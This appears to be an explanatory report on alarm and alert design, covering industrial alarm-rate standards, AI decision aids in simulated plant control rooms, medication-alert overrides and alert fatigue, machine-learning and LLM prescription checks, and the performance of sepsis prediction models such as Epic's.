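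Under these standards, an alarm must indicate an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. A message that a pump has started on schedule doesn't qualify, and neither does a fault the operator can do nothing about. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that operators need enough time to carry out a defined response before the situation gets worse. Suppose a tank will overflow three minutes after its high-level alarm, but sending someone to close the inlet takes eight minutes. The alarm is accurate but too late to prevent the overflow, so the engineers must lower the alarm limit or install an automatic shut-off.

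Engineers apply these tests in a process called rationalisation. They write an alarm philosophy, which sets out the plant's definitions and rules. Then they review every potential alarm against it and record their reason for each one they keep. They give each of these a priority, which should depend on how serious the consequences are and how quickly the operator has to act.

### Target rates for each operator

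IChemE compares the main targets for alarm rates. In normal operation, EEMUA asks for an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes, while one every ten minutes, or 144 a day, is acceptable under the IEC standard. When something goes wrong, both call for fewer than ten alarms in ten minutes. Emerson, which makes control systems, lists more typical targets, along with limits beyond which a plant should act. Its target for the average rate is looser, at up to two alarms every ten minutes.

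| Measure, per operator | Target | Act when |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | under 288 | over 432 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | over 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 5% |
| Low-priority share of alarms | about 80% | under 50% |
| Medium-priority share | about 15% | over 25% |
| High-priority share | about 5% | over 15% |
| Share from the ten most frequent alarms | 1% to 5% | over 20% |
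| Alarms active for more than 24 hours | under 5 on any day | over 5 |

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage. In its guidance on safety metrics, IChemE gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example, and counts the flood as over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The operators at Milford Haven received alarms at 25 times the rate that starts a flood. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, reports that even ten alarms in ten minutes may be manageable only for short periods, and that thousands of alarms a day are common in chemical plants.

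Hills measured two companies' alarm systems against the standards and found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the limit. Each engineer has a reason to rank their own alarm highly, but a high priority means little to an operator if a large share of alarms have it.

These targets measure workload, so a plant can meet all of them and still have operators who respond wrongly. It could even meet them by deleting useful alarms. In *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms*, the Energy Institute therefore asks companies to examine both the number of alarms and whether each high-priority alarm helps the operator understand the plant.

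In *Control systems*, the regulator HSE typically assumes for safety calculations that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to respond correctly one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a company may be able to claim a failure rate of one in a hundred. In the formula for remaining errors, these figures correspond to a response rate of 0.9, or at best 0.99. They are planning assumptions, and an operator in an alarm flood could do far worse.

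### Suppressing alarms and reviewing them

When an operator stops a pump for maintenance, the flow downstream falls to zero. A low-flow alarm would be vital while the pump was running, but now it gives the operator no useful information. With suppression by plant state, the control system detects conditions such as start-up or a stopped pump and holds back the alarms that are meaningless in those conditions. Hills estimated that targeted suppression, together with tuning and repairing certain alarms, could cut alarm rates by 30%.

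However, the control system has to identify the state correctly. At Milford Haven it had the wrong position for a crucial valve, and any suppression rule that relied on that signal would have had the same error.

Operators can also silence a nuisance alarm themselves, which engineers call shelving. A well-designed system brings the alarm back after a fixed time and keeps a list of shelved alarms. Pilots at Hageland Aviation had no such safeguard when they inhibited their terrain warnings.

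Alarm systems also deteriorate as equipment wears and engineers modify the plant. A worn sensor's reading may hover around the alarm limit, making the alarm "chatter", or go off hundreds of times. The standards therefore treat alarm management as a cycle of design, monitoring and audit. A new plant starts with the alarm philosophy, while an existing one can begin by measuring its alarm rates or auditing its practices.

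### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

Even with fewer alarms, the operator still has to work out the cause of a fault. Researchers in Ireland, Italy and Denmark used a simulated formaldehyde plant to test software that does some of this diagnosis (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025, *Managing the unexpected*). They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed data from 87. Each of four groups had more support than the last, and all faced the same three faults.

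In the simplest scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. The third fault made the reactor overheat and set off an alarm flood. Nobody could repair the fault from the control room, so the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a colleague worked on the equipment.

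| Support added to the previous group's | Two simpler faults | Overheating reactor with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered and prioritised alarms | No significant change in errors | Significantly fewer errors |
| Procedures on screen instead of paper | Faster response to the simplest fault, no significant change in errors | No significant change in errors |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery, no significant change in errors | No significant change in errors |

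Sorting the alarms thus reduced errors in the hardest case, while adding AI advice mainly saved time in the easier ones. The first result is only suggestive. Its p-value was 0.034, and with about 30 comparisons between those two groups, chance could have produced it. But participants with prioritised alarms also kept the reactor under control for longer, which makes a real benefit more likely.

The AI advice had no significant effect, but that is weak evidence too. With 21 people in each of the last two groups, the aid would have had to cut an error rate from 50% to about 12% for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

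Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, explain how the aid works. Its first part is an influence diagram, a network of probabilities and values that draws on expert knowledge of the plant. From the current readings ε it estimates the probability of each possible fault h, and it scores each action a by its expected utility:

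EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | ε)

U(a, h) is the value of taking action a if the fault is h, and the sum runs over all possible faults. The aid recommends the action with the highest score and displays only the procedure steps that currently apply, sometimes before any alarm sounds. If a step calls for a valve setting, a second model, trained by trial and error in the simulator, proposes an exact number. The aid checks this number against the range given by the influence diagram, which is the more transparent of the two models, and shows the operator the number only if it falls within that range. Otherwise it shows only the range.

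Abbas and colleagues compared 47 students, some working with this advice and some without. Those with it reacted and recovered faster and reported a lower workload, but the consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups. The aided students also scored lower on situational awareness, their grasp of what the plant was doing and would do next. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which lists increased awareness among the benefits. Eye-tracking showed that aided students focused more on the suggestion box than on the full procedure. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, describe the same trade-off and warn that awareness may fall as operators rely too much on the guidance.

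These three papers share a simulator and probably many of the same participants, so they aren't independent confirmations. A simulator lets researchers put dozens of people through an identical emergency, which no plant would allow. But the students knew they were in a test, and each session lasted under 20 minutes. A real operator may work for weeks without a serious fault, and attention to alarms would decline during those weeks.

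The experiment also couldn't measure how often people follow bad advice, because Abbas and colleagues treated the aid's suggestions as the ideal response. Researchers could test this by planting wrong suggestions, as Skitka's group did in its flight simulations.

### Nuclear control rooms and language models

Abbas and colleagues also summarise a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and others, in which 32 graduate students used an aid to choose the right procedure for a nuclear plant fault. Errors and decision time both fell by 25%, and the students reported less mental workload. The result for errors is more encouraging than in the formaldehyde studies, although the participants were again students.

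An operator can choose the right procedure and still carry it out incorrectly. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants made 22 errors in 518 tasks, or 4.25%. In six of these errors, participants confused similar names or codes, and in three they clicked the wrong window or button. Two displays were labeled "0 KBE DW101" and "0 KBE DW001". An aid that only recommends procedures would miss such slips, and clearer labels could prevent some of them without any alert.

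*NuHF Claw* (2026) proposes software that would follow the operator's progress through a procedure and continuously estimate the chance of a mistake. An LLM would give advice, and a separate probabilistic model would block recommendations that exceeded a risk limit. The operator would still make the final decision.

*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) connected GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to an experimental rig for small-reactor research. The researchers turned the sensor readings into sentences for the model and inserted impossible values, such as negative flow rates. GPT-4o flagged them and warned the operator. A fixed limit would also catch a negative flow rate, so this test doesn't establish that an LLM adds much to an ordinary alarm system. A harder test would be a case like Milford Haven, where each reading looked possible but the readings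 together contradicted the valve signal.

*ADMITBench* (2026) tests LLM advice for industrial plants by checking each recommendation against a profile of the plant's procedures, safety limits, and cause-and-effect relationships. So far it covers two reference cases, a stirred chemical reactor and a distillation column. An error in the profile can lead to a wrong verdict, so engineers have to review the profile as carefully as the advice. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't establish that the advice will work in a real control room, and alarm fatigue and automation bias need separate studies with operators.

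None of these studies of AI aids gives error rates from a working plant. Control systems already log alarms and manual interventions, which would provide much of the data needed to measure them. Amazu and colleagues report that companies rarely analyse these logs, and that one gas producer had stored its data in a way that made it hard to extract useful measures of operators' behaviour.

Abbas and colleagues used similar logs from the simulator to predict, with 95.8% accuracy, which participants would fail to handle a fault. A plant could use such a model to call a supervisor before the operator makes a serious mistake. But failures would be much rarer in a plant than among students facing one emergency after another, so most of the model's alarms could be false even if it stayed as accurate.

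## Medication warnings, from prescription to syringe

In a hospital, a doctor orders a drug, a pharmacist reviews the order and dispenses the drug, and a nurse or anaesthetist gives it to the patient. Software can check the order at each step. Most of the research covers prescribing, where the doctor is still at the screen and can change the order in seconds. Unlike a pilot with a collision warning, the doctor usually has time to think and often has information about the patient that the software lacks.

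### Rules that compare an order with the patient's record

A conventional prescribing checker compares the patient's record with a database of rules and raises an alert when one matches (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024, *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts*). The rules cover excessive doses, interactions between drugs, duplicate drugs, allergies, and conditions that make a drug unsafe. For example, one rule might list two drugs that together increase the risk of bleeding. If a patient takes one and the doctor orders the other, the alert appears regardless of how long the patient will take both.

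Hospitals often buy these rules from a vendor, which has good reasons to make them broad. It sells the same rules to hospitals with very different patients, and people blame it more readily for a missing warning than for an unnecessary one. A hospital can switch off alerts it finds useless, but this takes staff time, and the hospital is then responsible if one of those alerts would have mattered.

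Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston lost such tuning in May 2015, when it replaced its own system, which its staff had refined over years, with a commercial one. The number of alerts rose about fivefold. Researchers examined alerts that doctors in six of its intensive-care units had overridden, and many had mundane causes. The software warned about two blood thinners when the doctor was switching a patient from one to the other. It warned of an allergy to paracetamol in patients whose recorded allergy was to a tablet combining paracetamol with another drug. Unlike the old system, it also warned about potassium and magnesium for patients with poor kidney function, and doctors were usually right to override those warnings.

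### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In the studies, pharmacists, doctors or nurses compared the overrides with patients' charts and with guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

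These ranges are too wide for an average to mean much, but the differences between types of alert are informative. The table gives the review's results from Boston intensive-care units, where doctors overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. The researchers then judged 2,448 overrides, selected from common and clinically important kinds of alert.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Selected overrides judged appropriate |
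|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% |

Doctors overrode dose alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were wrong to override the dose alerts far more often. A hospital that looked only at override rates would treat the two alike. Doctors heeded nearly all the alerts about older patients, perhaps because these were the most specific to the patient. The estimates of how often doctors were right to override dose and older-patient alerts are rough, since they rest on only 41 and 21 overrides.

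Whether an override is appropriate also depends on the setting. In an outpatient study that Poly and colleagues include, reviewers judged only 12% of interaction-alert overrides appropriate, compared with 82% in the Boston units. One of the most common reasons doctors give for an override is "will monitor", which is more convincing in intensive care, where staff watch patients continuously, than for a patient who is going home.

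Among patients in the Boston study who received the drug, possible or definite harm from it followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones, a roughly sixfold difference. But appropriate overrides were so much more common that, by these rates, they preceded about 43 of the 56 cases of harm. Doctors sometimes accept a known risk because the alternative is worse, and some of their patients suffer the side effect. In 52 of the 56 cases, the drug was only a possible cause.

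Reviewers can also judge whether the alerts themselves are relevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a hospital's checker raised alerts on 10.5% of 374,133 medication orders. The researchers reviewed 382 alerts and found 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. They had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts was probably higher. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* cites another rule-based system that averaged 4.8 remarks per patient, 85% of which required no action.

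A checker can still reduce errors if doctors heed enough of its correct alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. Prescribing improved in 8 of the 13 randomised trials, compared with 50 of the 56 studies that tracked it before and after a change. Only 12 of those 56 accounted for seasonal variation, so other changes at the hospitals probably explain some of the apparent benefit. Only ten studies measured whether patients did better, and seven of them found an improvement, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay.

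Alerts may work better when they show the patient's own risk. *Improving Rural Medication Safety with AI* (Kim, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) describes a Canadian randomised trial of alerts that displayed each patient's estimated risk of injury on a "thermometer". Doctors reviewed 83.3% of these alerts and changed the treatment in 24.6% of cases. The risk of injury fell by 1.7 per 1,000 patients, which is a small improvement in an outcome that matters to patients.

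### Two explanations of alert fatigue

Doctors might miss an important alert because they are dealing with too many others at once (overload), or because they have seen the same alert so often that they no longer notice it (desensitisation). A hospital with an overload problem should cut the number of alerts, but one with a desensitisation problem might need to change how an old alert looks or retire it.

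Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. These clinicians received drug interaction and allergy alerts when prescribing, and reminders about recommended care such as vaccinations, usually when they opened a patient's record.

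Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. But the chance that a clinician would accept a given reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit. If that relationship is causal, adding a fourth reminder to a visit that already has three reduces the total number accepted by about 7%. The typical clinician in the study was already receiving 3.2 reminders per visit.

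The relationship may not be wholly causal, however. Patients with several illnesses trigger more reminders and leave doctors less time for each. A doctor who has time to act on only one reminder per visit will accept a smaller share when there are four, even without being tired of reminders.

Drug alerts were a poor test of either explanation because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate could hardly fall further. Nurse practitioners accepted these alerts more than four times as often as doctors, even after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology.

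To test for desensitisation, the researchers followed six new reminders for at least six months each. Only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline, and by late in the season many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians may have been desensitised before the study began, since they already received more than 4,000 reminders a year. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study with the opposite result, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trial recruitment fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

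The evidence on repeated alerts is consistent with both overload and desensitisation. For the typical clinician, 31.8% of drug alerts repeated one that the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. When clinicians overrode the first alert, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as uninformative alerts that add to overload, but a clinician who no longer reads a familiar alert could equally be called desensitised. A doctor who has already established that a patient tolerates two drugs together may also see no reason to reconsider. In any of these cases, the software could hold back the repeat until something relevant changes, such as the dose or the patient's kidney function.

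On balance, the evidence for overload is stronger. Ancker and colleagues mention studies in which the number of alerts had no relationship to the override rate, but that rate includes appropriate overrides. They also cite a study of interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner, in which the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time.

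A useful alert can be easy to dismiss if it appears at the wrong time. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for some other purpose. One participant reported having no alert fatigue because the alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them. A hospital with very bad alerts could therefore score well on a questionnaire about alert fatigue.

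Fewer alerts can make the remaining ones more effective. Ancker and colleagues mention a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts. A study in nine Dutch intensive-care units was a stronger test. The units began, in random order, to display only interaction alerts that experts considered high-risk. Graafsma and colleagues compared 9,887 patients treated before or after the change and report that patients received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations after it. Four of the units had no interaction alerts before, so part of the benefit may come from introducing alerts rather than trimming them.

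### What happens when doctors cannot ignore the alert

Doctors can't override a hard stop, so in the formula for remaining errors, the response rate to correct alerts and the share of false alerts that change a right decision both rise to 1. In the earlier prescribing example, a hard stop would block 90 wrong orders and 495 correct ones.

Brian Strom and colleagues tested an alert that was close to a hard stop at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. It warned against combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to receive either the new alert or the hospitals' usual warning. They counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

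Clinicians responded as intended to 57.2% of the near-hard stops and 13.5% of the usual warnings, according to Penn Medicine, the university health system where Strom worked. But the university's review board ended the trial after about six months because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately. Penn Medicine says none of them came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people". The two accounts may differ over whether a dangerous delay counts as harm if the patient recovers.

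The near-hard stop appeared 194 times. If those clinicians had responded as often as the comparison group, about 85 fewer of the alerts would have succeeded. Some of those 85 patients might have bled, but nobody could identify which ones, whereas the four patients affected by delays were known. The trial therefore doesn't establish whether the alert did more harm than good, but it does show that doctors sometimes have a sound reason to give two drugs that a rule treats as incompatible.

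The wider record of hard stops is fairly good. The trade site HealthITAnalytics reported on a review in which 11 of 15 studies found that hard stops improved the aspect of care they targeted. Half of the studies that looked at patients' health also found a benefit. Hard stops did better than soft stops in three of four direct comparisons.

A hard stop makes most sense for an order that is almost never right, such as a spinal injection of a drug that is lethal by that route. For drug combinations that doctors occasionally need, a soft stop that lets them continue after giving a reason is safer. If a hospital uses a hard stop for these combinations, it needs a quick way to authorise exceptions at night.

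### Flagging orders that look unusual

Rules only catch errors that somebody has anticipated. Statistical outlier detection instead learns from past records which drugs doctors prescribe to which patients, and flags orders that don't fit the pattern. In its simplest form, the software estimates P(d | x), the probability that a patient with characteristics x would receive drug d, and raises an alert when that probability falls below a threshold. The characteristics can include diagnoses, test results and other drugs. A diabetes drug for someone with normal blood sugar and no diabetes diagnosis could set off an alert even if no rule forbids it.

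In 2019 Segal and colleagues reported a trial of MedAware, a commercial system of this kind, at an 1,800-bed hospital in Israel. The system ran for several months without displaying its alerts while the researchers checked its performance. It then began showing alerts in one internal medicine department, alongside the existing rule-based system. Staff judged whether each alert was valid, and the researchers recorded how doctors responded.

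MedAware raised alerts on 0.4% of orders, compared with 37.1% for the older rule-based system. According to Graafsma and colleagues' summary, 85% of MedAware's alerts were clinically relevant and 43% led to a change, compared with 16% and 5.3% of the older system's alerts. The table converts these percentages into numbers per 1,000 orders.

| Per 1,000 orders | Rule-based system | MedAware |
|---|---|---|
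| Alerts | 371 | 4 |
| Clinically relevant alerts | 59 | 3.4 |
| Alerts that led to a change | 20 | 1.7 |
| Alerts for each change | 19 | 2.3 |

MedAware was far less burdensome for each change it prompted, but the rules prompted more than ten times as many changes. A hospital that replaced its rules with MedAware would lose most of those changes, although some may have been trivial. The study didn't measure how many errors both systems missed, so MedAware's sensitivity is unknown.

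About 60% of MedAware's alerts came after the pharmacy had dispensed the drug, when the patient's condition changed. For example, a dose that was safe when prescribed can become dangerous if the patient's kidneys begin to fail. The older system checked orders only when doctors wrote them, so it could not catch this kind of error.

The two approaches also flag different orders. AHRQ PSNet's *Using a machine learning system to identify and prevent medication prescribing errors* summarises a later evaluation in which reviewers judged 79.7% of MedAware's alerts clinically valid. The existing checker would not have generated 68.2% of MedAware's alerts. This low overlap is a better argument for adding an outlier system than the system's accuracy alone.

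But outlier detection can miss a mistake that doctors at a hospital often make, because the mistake becomes part of the normal pattern. The software may also flag an unusual treatment that a specialist has chosen for good reason. Rules based on evidence about the drugs themselves don't depend on local habits, which is another reason to keep them.

Other researchers have combined machine learning with rules. Graafsma and colleagues describe a French system that selects prescriptions for pharmacists to review. Its positive predictive value was 74%, against 54% for the conventional checker, and its sensitivity was 74%, against 69%. A stricter threshold can't explain the gain, because both figures rose. A Korean hospital used a combined system for child outpatients and a limited set of drugs, and its monthly alerts fell from 1,613 to 158. About 73% of the errors the system flagged were real,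 and it caught 81% of errors.

Another approach is to filter existing alerts by predicting which ones doctors will act on. In a US study of nearly 3.5 million alerts, the best model could have hidden 54% of them while keeping at least 99% of those that doctors acted on. The danger is that the model learns from doctors who already override too many alerts. If they wrongly ignore dose alerts, as they often did in Boston, the filter will learn to hide those alerts. Training it on expert judgements of which alerts mattered would be safer, but these cost much more to collect.

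Of the ten AI systems that Graafsma and colleagues reviewed, only the Israeli and Korean ones were in use in a hospital, and no study had tested its system on data from other hospitals. Prescribing habits vary, so an order that is unusual in one hospital may be routine in another. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a newer review, lists a model that its developers also tested on new cases as they arose. The model caught 80% of errors, and its reported scores imply that about 64% of its flags were correct.

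### Language models in the pharmacy

Pharmacists check whether an order makes sense for the patient, then prepare the drug and its label. Even when the prescription is correct, an error on the label can lead the patient to take the wrong dose. If a doctor orders one tablet a week and the label says one a day, a patient who follows it will take seven times the intended dose. A rule that checks only the original order would not catch this error.

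LLMs suit this task because doctors word and abbreviate directions in many ways. Pais and colleagues used them to check directions at Amazon Pharmacy (*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, 2024). Later studies have tried automated checks of whether the prescription itself is right, which is harder to determine.

*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) compared several ways of checking real prescriptions, 7.4% of which contained errors. A senior pharmacist with more than ten years' experience, working from memory, raised no false alarms but found fewer errors than a rule-based checker. The rule-based checker found 67.6% of the errors but raised one false alert for every correct one. Another system found 70.3% of the errors. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 500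 prescriptions, 37 of them with errors, in which case the second system caught one more faulty prescription than the rule-based checker.

The researchers took the correct answers from a second review by the same pharmacist, this time aided by information retrieved from the project's own knowledge base. Any error that the pharmacist missed and the knowledge base did not cover would have counted as a correct prescription. The comparison also cannot show how much the knowledge base helped the pharmacist, because the aided review was correct by definition. An independent panel would have been a better standard.

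*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested an LLM system in general practice, where patients may take a dozen drugs for years without anyone reconsidering the combination. The study compared the system's reviews of 277 patients with a clinician's judgement. The clinician found a significant prescribing problem in 206 patients, and the system flagged all of them. It also flagged 12 of the 71 patients without such a problem, a specificity of 83.1%.

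But the system correctly identified the problem in only 121 of the 206 patients and was partly right in the other 85. It got both the problem and the remedy right in fewer than half of cases. A sensitivity of 100% therefore overstates how much the system would help a busy doctor, who might find the real problem by investigating every flagged patient, but might instead correct the lesser problem that the system described and leave the serious one in place.

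Three-quarters of these patients had a problem, which helps explain why 94.5% of the flags were correct. If only one patient in ten had a problem, about 40% of the flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. That might still be acceptable for a periodic review, where a pharmacist can work through a list of flagged patients without interrupting anyone, but it would be less acceptable for a pop-up during every consultation.

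Both studies scored checks against a reviewer's judgement, which leaves open how doctors and pharmacists would respond to the advice.

### The last checks before the patient receives the drug

After the pharmacist approves an order, someone can still pick up the wrong package. Kim and colleagues describe a French hospital that introduced a robot to dispense single doses, and automated cabinets, for elderly inpatients. Administration errors fell by 53%, wrong-drug errors by 93.7% and wrong-dose errors by 79.1%. The hospital compared periods before and after the change and reorganised its staff's work at the same time, so the robot may not account for the whole reduction. But it prevented errors without requiring nurses to respond to alerts.

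Cameras can help check loose pills. In a US study that Kim and colleagues include, pharmacists discussing software that identifies pills from images said they would prefer it to work with them rather than replace them. They wanted it to show its confidence level and which similar pills it might confuse with the one in the picture. This would help them decide when to look more closely, whereas a plain tick would give them less reason to look at all.

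In many hospitals, nurses scan barcodes on the drug and the patient's wristband at the bedside, and software compares both with the order. This catches a drug meant for another patient, but it can't detect that the doctor ordered the wrong drug. Another US study in Kim and colleagues' review found that staff relied too heavily on the barcode and skipped verbal checks. This is the same overreliance that occurred in the flight simulations, since the verbal checks might have caught errors that the scanner could not.

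In an operating theatre, an anaesthetist may choose a vial, fill a syringe and inject the drug within minutes, without a pharmacist or second nurse to check it. In 2024, Chan and colleagues reported a head-mounted camera system that detects a wrong vial before the injection. The timing matters because a later warning can only help staff treat the consequences.

Wrong vials are rare, so even a very accurate camera could produce mostly false alerts. The anaesthetist can check most of them in a few seconds by rereading the label, whereas a doctor who receives a drug interaction alert may have to look through weeks of test results to check it.

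## Alarms for sepsis and deterioration in hospital patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), it leads to about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Staff can easily miss it because early signs, such as a fast pulse or mild confusion, have many other causes. Many hospitals therefore use software that scans every patient's record and alerts staff when the risk looks high.

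An alert for sepsis or deterioration helps only if it comes before staff would have noticed the problem themselves. A sepsis alert that appears after the doctor has ordered antibiotics may be accurate but too late to prevent an error.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018. It used logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and converts the total into a risk score. The model recalculated this score every 15 minutes. Epic developed it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers tested it properly.

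*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of these involved sepsis, giving a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%.

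Even these figures overstate the alert's usefulness, because doctors were already treating most of the 843 patients. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged stays to find one patient whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

Epic replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit doctors and nurses better. That would have reduced the burden of alerts, but also lowered the sensitivity, which was already only 33%. The two sides also disagreed about how to define sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which don't show precisely when the illness began. If the starting time is vague, a model can get credit for a warning that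 came after treatment started.

The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the score could rise because of their suspicion. The 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites an analysis in which the model's success at identifying high-risk patients was 87% over the whole hospital stay. It fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before they ordered a blood culture. The commentary also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

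Results varied widely between hospitals. Researchers usually measure such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The first version scored 0.63 in Michigan, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside evaluations. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that it did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are the hospitals where a good alarm could help the most people.

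### What version 2 improved

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of one weighted sum, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Version 1 kept running in the background, so they could compare the two on the same patients. They set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table shows the results for version 2.

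| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis wrongly flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

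Version 2 beat version 1 at every site. At the same sensitivity, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by version 1 had sepsis, and version 2 roughly doubled that share (the positive predictive value). MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, had the least sepsis but a better positive predictive value than Michigan, because the model wrongly flagged far fewer of its patients. A hospital also can't copy another's threshold. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases in Michigan, whereas Emory, in Atlanta, reached the same sensitivity at 37 and would have had many more false alerts at 14.

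The bottom row of the table is much less favourable than the one above it because it counts individual scores, not patients. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a patient can stay above the threshold for hours without developing sepsis in the next twelve hours. Wong and colleagues found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after the first would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but it wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

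The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Version 2 is unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan. If we count them as missed, sensitivity there falls to about 42%.

However, the new model gives useful warning when it is right. For correctly flagged patients, the median alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. Accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers used only scores from before that point, whereas version 1 had done poorly on this test.

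The definition of sepsis causes two further problems. To count as a case, a patient had to have a culture and antibiotics as well as signs of organ failure, so an alert that led a doctor to order both could help the patient meet the definition and make the alert count as correct. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would not count as a case, so the study could not detect the most serious kind of miss. Rates of recorded sepsis did not change after the hospitals adopted version 2, which suggests that alerts had little effect on which patients counted as cases. The omission of untreated patients is still a problem, and is one reason to look at deaths as well as diagnoses.

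### TREWS and the clinicians who responded quickly

Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which also uses machine learning to detect sepsis. It prompts a clinician to evaluate each alert and confirm or dismiss it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study with 20 clinicians at a hospital that adopted TREWS, reports that the hospital had previously used a pop-up based on fixed rules. Unlike an ordinary pop-up, the confirmation step gives the hospital a record of who looked at the patient and when.

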